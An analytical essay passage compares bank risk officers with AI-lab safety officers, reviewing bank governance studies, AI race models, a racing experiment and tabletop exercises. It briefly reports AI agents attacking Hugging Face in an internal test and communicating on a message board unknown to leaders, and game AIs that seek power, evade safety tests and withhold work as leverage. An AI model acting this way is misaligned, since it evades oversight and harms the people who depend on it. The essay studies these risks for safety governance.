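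Moore's story can't show how often this happens, because risk officers don't give evidence to parliament when their warnings prove wrong or their banks listen.

### Rank and reporting line

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure how much authority risk officers had. They collected information by hand on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They scored each company on an index that combined facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how closely the board oversaw risk. Relative pay is a clever measure because a high salary, unlike an impressive title, costs the bank money.

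Their main outcome in the version published in 2013 was tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. That version reports that banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The working paper also found that these banks had held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that caused much of the damage. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk afterwards.

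Nobody can tell from an index's total which part mattered. A company that wanted to copy the safer banks wouldn't know whether to promote its risk officer, pay the officer more, or find more attentive directors. Share prices also leave out some of the harm, since taxpayers bore part of the cost of the crisis.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked separately at the chief risk officer's rank and reporting line. They used 2006 data on 372 American banks and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 49 banks had a chief risk officer on the executive board, and their shares did no better than the others'.

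The reporting line seemed to matter much more. Aebi and colleagues had data on reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and other characteristics, they compared banks with each reporting line to similar banks with neither. For every $100 invested at the start of the crisis, shareholders kept about $24 more if the bank's risk officer reported to the board, and about $28 less if the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits showed the same pattern.

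These are enormous differences, and they come from very few banks. Seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of the result. The comparison does have one strength that is easy to miss. All six of the officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, and so did five of the seven who reported to the directors. The two groups therefore had similar rank and differed mainly in whom they answered to. (Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had a professional interest in the conclusion that risk officers deserve more standing.)

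Aebi and colleagues also found that having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, and each additional meeting with better ones. Taken literally, their main estimate implies that a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to do any good, and the average was about four. The estimate is rough, but a company can easily set up a committee that rarely meets, and an officer who can appeal only to such a committee gains little from it.

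Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to increase shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that looked profitable at the time. It is therefore unclear why reporting to such directors would help a risk officer. The seven boards may have been unusual, in which case the reporting line was partly a sign that their directors already cared about risk.

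Competition made a strict risk officer hard to defend before the crisis. Aebi and colleagues point out that a bank that held back during the boom would have earned less than its rivals, and its managers would have had to explain this to investors. Among all 372 banks, those with the best returns in 2005 and 2006 tended to lose the most afterwards. Judged by the share price, an officer who correctly urged caution would therefore have looked wrong for a year or two.

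### How an officer can add to the risk

Several American scandals around the turn of the century led to new rules on risk, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 to see how those with a chief risk officer used derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, these banks were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults. They weren't more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

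JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. This is weak evidence, because holdings of these products rose sharply across the industry in those years. The contrast with futures and forwards is better evidence, because a bank that was simply growing would probably have bought more of those too. But larger holdings don't necessarily mean larger losses. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, and a bank with good controls can sensibly take some risks that a careless one should avoid.

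Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the officers wanted the derivatives. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, and they won it back by promising to raise profits. They did this partly by shrinking the financial cushions that protected banks from their own mistakes, Pernell said in an American Sociological Association release. The other explanation, which the researchers call organisational licensing, is that the appointment reassured managers on the trading desks, who policed themselves less because risk now seemed to be somebody else's job.

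A hypothetical example shows how licensing can make a bank more dangerous even if its risk officer stops some dangerous trades. Suppose the trading desks propose 100 dangerous trades a year. With no risk officer, the desk managers feel responsible and stop 50 of them. After the bank appoints an officer, the managers relax and stop only 20, so 80 reach the officer. If the officer can only advise and talks the traders out of a quarter of these, 60 dangerous trades go ahead, ten more than before. An officer with a veto who stops half leaves 40. The appointment reduces the number of dangerous trades only if the officer stops more than 30 of the 80.

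This is how all three studies can be right. Pernell and colleagues compared banks that had a chief risk officer with banks that didn't, so their result includes officers with very little authority. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the risk staff were, and found in their working paper that banks with stronger risk staff traded fewer derivatives. Licensing would also explain why banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse than banks with neither reporting line, since those officers may have reassured people without restraining them. Engineers at an AI lab could relax in the same way if they assume the safety officer will catch whatever they miss.

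Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because in Pernell's account promotion gave risk officers much more power, and they used some of it to encourage the trades. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of chief risk officers, found that they disagreed about their role. Some wanted an influential voice in the bank's main decisions, while others wanted to build risk into how it measured performance. Either kind could have high rank, good pay and access to the board, and still rarely want to stop anything. Anthropic's advertisement for someone who enjoys balancing catastrophic risk against staying on the frontier describes a somewhat similar outlook.

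None of the three studies directly measured what the officers were trying to achieve. The officers' aims may matter, since many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian officers had different aims or whether their chief executives and investors kept them under better control.

### Cautious banks and strong officers

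The most serious objection to the encouraging studies is what researchers call reverse causation, in which a bank's caution comes first and leads it to appoint a strong risk officer. A chief executive who dislikes risk might both avoid bad loans and hire a well-paid risk officer with direct access to the board. That bank would do well in a crisis, and its risk officer would look effective even if they had never changed a decision.

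Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006 to explain returns in 2007 and 2008, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. An older habit of caution could still have caused both the reporting lines and the returns. They acknowledged this problem and wrote that they had no valid statistical method for removing it. They did try controlling for how far each bank's shares had fallen in the 1998 crisis. If habitual caution explained the link between reporting lines and returns, this should have weakened the link, but it stayed about as strong. The check isn't decisive, because among these larger banks the 1998 returns did little to predict those in 2007 and 2008.

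In a working paper that followed banks from 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks had less risk in the years when their risk management was stronger. Because they compared each bank with itself at different times, permanent differences between banks can't explain this result. However, a bank might have become more cautious and strengthened its risk staff at the same time, perhaps because a new chief executive wanted both. The result held when Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether earlier risk had shaped later controls, but such tests can't measure a change in how a bank's leaders feel about risk.

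Reverse causation could also explain the discouraging study's result. A bank that planned to trade more credit derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, and the officer would then seem to have caused the trading.

The cleanest test would force banks to appoint risk officers. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the crisis, came close by requiring large banks to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee. The committees didn't make banks less risky, and banks' overall risk and tail risk rose after they appointed the officers, though their expected frequency of default and use of derivatives didn't. Banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance and filled the posts with people who couldn't or wouldn't challenge anyone. These results make it more likely that some of the benefit in the earlier studies came from banks that already wanted a strong officer.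 They don't show that authority is useless, because a law can much more easily require a bank to have a risk officer than to give that officer influence.

### A similar study of AI labs

To repeat this work on frontier labs, a researcher would first need to know whom each safety officer reports to, who can dismiss them, how their pay compares with that of the chief executive and the head of research, and how large a computing budget they control. The case of NASA's safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for money, shows why the budget matters. The researcher would also need to know how often the officer recommended a delay and what happened next. The bank studies had no such record, so they used rank and pay to estimate influence. Labs publish little of this information.

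Measuring the outcome would be harder still. A bad loan eventually appears in a bank's accounts, but a lab can release a dangerous model and, by luck, cause no harm. Counting incidents could make good officers look bad, because a lab that monitors its models carefully will find and report more of them than one that doesn't. To compare labs fairly, outside investigators would have to use the same definition of an incident at every lab and search equally hard in each.

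Even with perfect information, there are too few labs to repeat the bank studies. METR found only twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025. Suppose the safety officer reported to the board at six of them and to the chief executive at the other six, and that three labs then had a serious accident, all in the second group. If the reporting line made no difference, chance alone would still put all three accidents in that group about one time in eleven. Twelve cases are also too few to adjust for the size of the lab, the ability of its models and the caution of its founders all at once, the way the bank studies adjusted for differences between banks. And labs copy one another's safeguards and hire one another's staff, so the twelve cases aren't fully independent.

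Studying launches would produce more data, since each lab releases several models a year. The researcher could compare a lab's launches before and after a change in the officer's position, much as Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself. OpenAI's reported transfer of safety oversight from Altman to Chen in March 2026 would be an obvious case, but OpenAI's models also became much more capable that year, so any rise in accidents could have come from either change.

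## Race models and an experiment on falling behind

There are too few frontier labs to study the way researchers studied banks, but researchers can examine the pressure between labs using models and experiments. Economists model a race as a set of rules and work out what a sensible competitor would do. Experimenters pay volunteers to race each other. Both methods help explain how a company can believe a warning and still go ahead. An executive may accept everything the safety officer says about the danger and still think that waiting wouldn't reduce it, because a rival would launch something just as dangerous a month later.

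### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

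A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. Or the rival can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which makes it slightly faster than the leader and gives it a victory worth just under *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays if

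*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without letting the rival overtake it. The leader has no reason to choose less safety, since that would only increase its own chance of disaster. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Enmity | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
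|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| Anything above 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, and the leader's safety officer warns that the chance of disaster is 60%. The executives already know this. If the officer persuades them to raise safety from 0.4 to 0.5, the rival can overtake them and win the race with a safety of just under 0.3, raising the chance of disaster to about 70%. This is a simple form of Anthropic's collective-action argument. The leader is right that a rival who overtook it would be less careful, because a less capable team can win only by taking less care.

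In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Extra teams matter because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, because a team that can't tell how close the race is doesn't know how much safety it would have to give up to win.

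The model becomes hard to believe in the last row of the table, where two equally capable teams choose no safety at all, and so certain disaster, even if they barely mind losing to each other. They do this because the smallest cut in safety decides the whole race. In practice, a lab that skips a week of testing only slightly improves its chance of launching first, and the lab that launches second still has a product to sell. Labs also release several AI models a year, so losing one race sets a lab back much less than it does in the race model.

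The model also makes disaster depend only on the winner's safety, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any lab had won the race. In the model, every team also knows exactly how safe it is, whereas real labs need a safety officer to find out.

### A race for £2

Real people may not calculate this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points,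 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who lost the race faced no setback, and a rival's Unsafe choices could hurt a player only by making them lose.

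The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round against a rival who also never changes:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a player does best by matching the rival, whether the rival is Safe or Unsafe. But two Safe players can't easily keep choosing Safe, because a player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. As in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

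Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often players chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

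After seeing early results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That suggests a large enough difference in risk does matter, but the groups also differed in other ways. They played months apart, and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

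The first prediction failed, which is discouraging for anyone whose job is to report how large a risk is. The players saw their accumulated risk on the screen in every round, and a much higher maximum did not visibly change what they did. But they were playing for a couple of pounds, and an executive facing a 90% chance of ruin might be more attentive.

The results that gave the paper its title came from a search through the data afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average.

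This finding is fairly robust, because the effect appeared in every version of the main regression that tested for it. It was weaker under the method Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allowed each pair of players its own general level of recklessness. Under that method, the rival's choice multiplied the odds by about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

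The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. Four versions of the main regression included the player's position, and it was significant in only one of them (*p* = 0.048). In that version, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. But if the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. In two simpler versions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe overall. Someone who tries several analyses can easily get one result at this significance level by chance.

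A player can also fall behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often. This makes it hard to tell whether a player who is behind chooses Unsafe out of fear of losing or out of a habit of copying the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

The researchers interpreted the results with a computer model in which people tend to imitate strategies that earn more. Two of its four strategies copy the rival's last choice, and differ only in whether they open with Safe or Unsafe. In a version where people strongly favoured higher earnings, always choosing Unsafe did best at the 10% maximum, opening with Unsafe and then copying did best at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying did best at 90%. But the version that best matched the volunteers needed a lot of random behaviour, so the match is weak evidence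 that people used these strategies. The success of the copier that opens with Safe also depends on the rule that losers can't suffer a setback, because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival. Coming second wouldn't protect a real company from a catastrophe.

Every volunteer had a rival and the prize never changed, so the experiment can't measure how much competition adds to recklessness. That would take a comparison with people who develop the same technology alone or for a smaller prize. The best-supported finding is the narrower one that people respond to a competitor's last move, which raises the question of whether a company would also respond to a competitor that stopped.

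### When it helps to see a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when it would. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still improving its technology, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

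Each firm compares the rate at which further development would increase its profits with the rate at which it risks disaster. While profits grow faster, the firm would continue even if its rival had stopped, and seeing the rival stop only shows the firm that it can pull further ahead. Once the danger exceeds the gain in profits, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too, so seeing the rival stop helps only from that point on.

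If the firms can watch each other perfectly, they never go beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice at once and then also prefer to stop. They still advance the technology at least as far as a single firm without competitors would have, so watching each other limits the race but doesn't prevent it. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm has less reason to stop first, because its rival will keep racing in the meantime and the danger will continue. If the delay is long enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster.

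The firms may also distrust each other. Suppose each suspects that its rival is the kind of firm that would never stop, whatever it saw. Faster news can then make matters worse. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the danger is extreme: if the unit of time is a year, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. Suppose each firm gives only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and that both in fact are. Their formulas then give these outcomes:

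| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What the two firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Three years | Either both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| One year | Both race until disaster |
| Six months | One may stop first and the other follow, but they may still race until disaster |

With a delay of three years, a firm that waits for proof has to live through years of danger, so it may as well stop and hope its rival does too. With a delay of one year, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and neither does. With six months, stopping first is worth the risk, because a willing rival will soon follow. The guarantee is still weak, because at this level of trust the theory only caps the chance that two willing firms never stop at about 97%. If each firm thought there was a 20% chance that the other was willing to stop,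 the cap would fall to about 12%.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that slowing AI down would require companies to share information about their development, along with tools to verify what they share. He compared this to nuclear arms control. That seems right as a long-term goal, but given the one-year row, a half-built verification system could be worse than none. Clark quotes this result too, though his practical advice doesn't address it.

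News of real pauses has come out fairly slowly. Anthropic disclosed its several-week training pause in a post at the end of August 2026, so a rival that relied on the post might have learned of the pause too late to join it. Evaluators who work inside the labs could shorten that delay if the labs let them report a pause immediately.

Real pauses also end, as OpenAI's did after 11 days. In a second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the most advanced technology is ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, and *λ* the rate of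 disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety. If *λ* is constant, then:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, and they race
- from there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.9 allows either outcome. If safety research speeds up to 0.6 of the firms' top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The disaster rate is then above both, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research shortens the wait, so both firms lose less by holding back.

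In this model, a warning could make pacing possible, for example if a lab's safety officer found that *λ* was 0.9 when everyone had believed it was 0.4. But the rival would also have to believe the finding, and might suspect a trick to slow its work. An officer whose evidence outsiders can check is therefore more useful than one who can only convince their own chief executive.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they release it. The longer a firm can hide a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival finds out, so pacing is harder to sustain. Between the two boundaries, pacing fails once models can stay hidden for longer than a certain time. This version of the theory, in which a model poses no danger until its release, probably understates the problem of hidden models, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never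 meant for release.

### One player on each side

In all of this work, a company is a single player, so nobody inside it gives a warning or is overruled. The player knows the danger, or at least the rules that produce it, and weighs it against the prize. This can explain why a well-informed company goes ahead, but not cases in which the information never reached the person who decided. For example, Marshall's director heard on the morning of the Challenger launch that everyone now agreed, and the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board.

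Adding a safety officer to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests what a veto might do. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader wins with a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose the leader's safety officer insists on full safety and cannot be overruled, and the rival knows this before it chooses its own safety level. The rival can win with a safety of just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. The leader loses the race, but it values a safe victory by its rival at half a victory of its own, so the outcome is worth about 0.45 to it, compared with 0.2 for winning the dangerous race. An executive in this position should therefore want an officer with the power to stop the launch.

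An officer who could only advise wouldn't have this effect, because the rival would expect the executive to reject the advice and would cut its own safety in response. The veto also has to be strict, since a small increase in safety can let a reckless rival win the race. Finally, it has to last, because a rival has less reason to rely on a veto if the company can amend the policy that created it, as Anthropic amended its pledge to pause.

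Nobody has tested this on volunteers. A test would need at least two people in each company, one who sees the risk and one who decides, and would have to vary the first person's powers between groups. Some role-play exercises put several people in each company, but they lack much of the control an experiment needs.

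## Tabletop exercises about AI companies

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and work through a scenario, usually in a single session of a few hours. A facilitator describes the opening situation, for example a lab that has just built a model as good as its own engineers. The players discuss it, bargain with one another and announce what they will do. The facilitator then decides what happens, and the next turn starts from there. The method comes from war games, and by the 1960s strategists were using it to study nuclear catastrophes.

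Players in a tabletop exercise can invent moves, such as leaking a test result, stalling a regulator or keeping a warning out of a report, whereas companies in the race models and the two-player experiment could only choose from moves the researchers had given them. In most exercises, the facilitator decides whether an invented move works, and may roll dice or compare the resources of the players involved. Larger games sometimes have separate umpires. The result depends partly on the facilitator's or umpire's opinion of how the world works.

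Like the race models, most exercises about AI are still limited because they treat a company as one team with a single set of aims.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried it as a free-form role-play in 2017 and gave it fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and what the facilitators learned from running it. A game usually has four teams, two playing governments, such as the United States and China, and two playing technology companies, such as Google and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

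Each turn has three steps:

1. Every team chooses up to two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, and decides where to put its AI research.
2. All the teams commit themselves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can also keep its actions or its research secret after the turn.
3. The facilitator works out all the results together, taking account of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and tells the players how the world has changed.

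Research moves the teams along a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. In the online version, the tree has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns to act in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Lower levels bring "concerns", the harmful side effects of AI products, which players can use actions to reduce.

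Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all teams lose if anyone builds transformative AI with too little safety.

Suppose a company's latest product has flooded the world with disinformation. The company can use one of its two actions to deal with that and the other to negotiate with the government. Its competitor secretly uses both actions to get ahead. The first company has used half its turn on caution, and its players won't know what the competitor did until it shows up in the results, if it ever does. This imitates competitive pressure rather well, since the players have to weigh a visible loss against a danger that may never materialise.

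The game represents safety as a choice about how to spend limited actions and research, and it has no safety officer. Teammates may disagree about that choice, but the rules give no player private test results or the right to stop a launch. In one session that the players wrote up, one person played Alphabet and another played Tencent, so neither had a teammate who could object.

### What the facilitators remember of 43 games

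The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that technology firms generally ended up racing each other, and that they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They credit pauses before the arrival of artificial general intelligence with better outcomes, but report that no team delayed a deployment because of an imminent safety concern. So players did sometimes hold back, but apparently not because a particular product looked dangerous just before its release, which is when a safety officer's warning usually comes.

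The facilitators could compare what companies promised with what they did, because a facilitator hears what a company tells the government and also sees its secret research choices. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a real lab, and could do so for OpenAI's Superalignment team only after a leak to *Fortune*.

Governments didn't make up for the companies' neglect. In most games the companies moved faster than governments could plan, and governments generally made policy in response to problems that had already happened. A safety officer who took a warning to a regulator in one of these games would often have found the regulator still dealing with the previous generation of AI.

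But the designers built some of this into the game by giving companies the lead unless governments acted early, because they thought the real world worked that way. The race between companies may also partly reflect the rules, since a team that has to win by the end of the afternoon has a reason to hurry. The results show that people behave this way in a game with such incentives, but they are weaker evidence that real labs face the same incentives.

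How the study collected its evidence adds to the doubt. All of it comes from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and are among the paper's four authors. They had talked regularly about their games, so their impressions aren't independent. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating how strongly eleven themes had featured, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they mostly had to rely on memory, in some cases of a game played almost four years earlier. They probably remember games in which a company lied to a government better than games in which a company quietly did its safety work.

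For the study itself, each of the three listed their own answers to three broad questions. They then grouped the answers together in a session led by Alexander Saeri, the one author who hadn't run games. This is a sensible way to organise impressions, but it doesn't produce a count, so "often" could mean a third of the games or nearly all of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of the themes on the form, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers, but not disputes inside a company.

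The players weren't typical either. Existing groups had arranged to play 38 of the games, and the other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. People who care about AI safety would presumably protect it more than the average executive would, so their neglect of it in the game is striking. But someone who distrusts technology companies may enjoy playing a ruthless one, and the study can't separate these two effects.

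The study also has no control group. Nobody played the same scenario with and without a competitor, or with and without a person in charge of safety, so the study can't establish what caused the neglect. The designers did change the game in 2023, adding a chart of AI governance policies, but the study doesn't include those games.

Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, so none of this makes it a bad exercise. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, reports that leading AI labs have used it and that participants are surveyed before and after play to measure its effects on them. Four of the 43 games were for groups from AI companies. Those players know how launch disputes go, and a facilitator could have learned a lot by asking them afterwards which moments felt familiar.

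### A safety team in the AI 2027 exercise

An exercise by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to including a safety officer. It is based on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. According to the AI 2027 website, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins just after an American company has built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy.

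The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Its version starts in January 2028 and has roles for the American government, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The leading AI company has two roles, one for its leadership and one for its safety team. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else and rolls dice when the result of an action is uncertain.

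According to the invitation, players should act as their characters realistically would, given what they know and want. It doesn't list any formal powers for the safety team. A player could advise the leadership, refuse to sign a report, go to the press or try to shut down a training run, and the facilitator would decide whether this worked. If the safety team tries to stop a run that the leadership wants to continue, a facilitator who thinks real safety teams usually lose such fights may give it a one-in-six chance. A more optimistic facilitator might give it one in two. Either number could be reasonable, but the facilitator's choice largely settles in advance how much authority the safety team has.

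Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session he took part in with about a dozen people, where one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem. That role combined people in very different positions. A campaigner outside the lab can speak freely but sees almost nothing of what happens inside it, while a safety officer sees the test results but can lose their job for talking about them. Someone who plays both doesn't have to choose between seeing the results and being free to discuss them.

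Steven Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice gave him an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Using dice is clever because the players have to handle an AI whose aims nobody chose. Exercises could also use a die to decide whether a safety officer's alarming test result is real.

Other players' accounts suggest when a safety team is likely to be heard, although they contain little about particular warnings. One player compared two versions of the exercise. In the first, the rules made the American president far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect a real one to be. He arranged an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was careful, while the American government and the leading lab cared little about losing control of AI. China had less computing power and less to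 offer in a deal, and the AIs won easily.

These games support the idea that safety staff need a powerful ally. They don't show how staff might gain one, because in the first variation the president was worried from the start. There were also only two games, with different players and different starting conditions.

The second game also went wrong at an earlier stage, when the labs' safety tests didn't detect the AI's desire for power. The tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. A safety team with a veto would have had no test result to justify using it. During a power struggle inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. A safety officer's right to stop a training run is therefore more useful if the officer, or somebody who takes the officer's instructions, can physically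 shut the run down.

In another session, the American AI refused to help build more capable models until people it trusted were running the labs. The company couldn't continue without its work, so the AI had something like the veto that safety staff usually lack. A research team that refused to work on an unsafe model might have similar power, at least until the company could replace the team with AI.

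We could probably learn more about safety teams from the AI Futures Project's exercise than from any other, given who has played it. But players are not allowed to reveal who else took part or who said what. This rule helps lab employees speak frankly but also keeps the most relevant information private. An organiser could publish what the safety team warned of and what the leadership did next, without naming anyone.

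### Companies without a safety officer

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley, describes D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame. The game puts about 40 players into teams for three rounds. Some teams play companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others play governments, investors, the public and the AI. There are no budgets or limits on computing power. If the OpenAI team wants to release a model, it can announce the release, and only the game master can block it. These light rules make the game quick to learn, but the company barely makes a launch decision, because delay carries no penalty and nobody inside it has to agree to the release.

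The designer's ideas for an improved version include giving each player on a company's team a fixed role. A chief executive would control resources, a chief technology officer would train models, and a chief operating officer would deal with other companies. The list doesn't include a safety officer. The designer considers making AI safety non-profits a separate faction, but doubts that they should be players and suggests they might help run the game instead. Phoenix had already removed the European Union from his version because its players found little to do. A safety officer with no powers might be cut for the same reason. That would be a sensible choice for a game designer, but some real safety officers have much the same complaint of being bored and ignored.

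RAND runs exercises for government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In Day After AGI, a separate American series by RAND, players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis.

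These exercises leave out the company's decision to launch. In the European scenario, criminals already have the model when play begins. The exercises are still relevant to a safety officer who is considering warning someone outside the company, because they train the people who would receive the warning. An extra turn set a month earlier, in which an anonymous employee of the company behind FlowGPT warns a ministry, would test whether officials knew how to respond.

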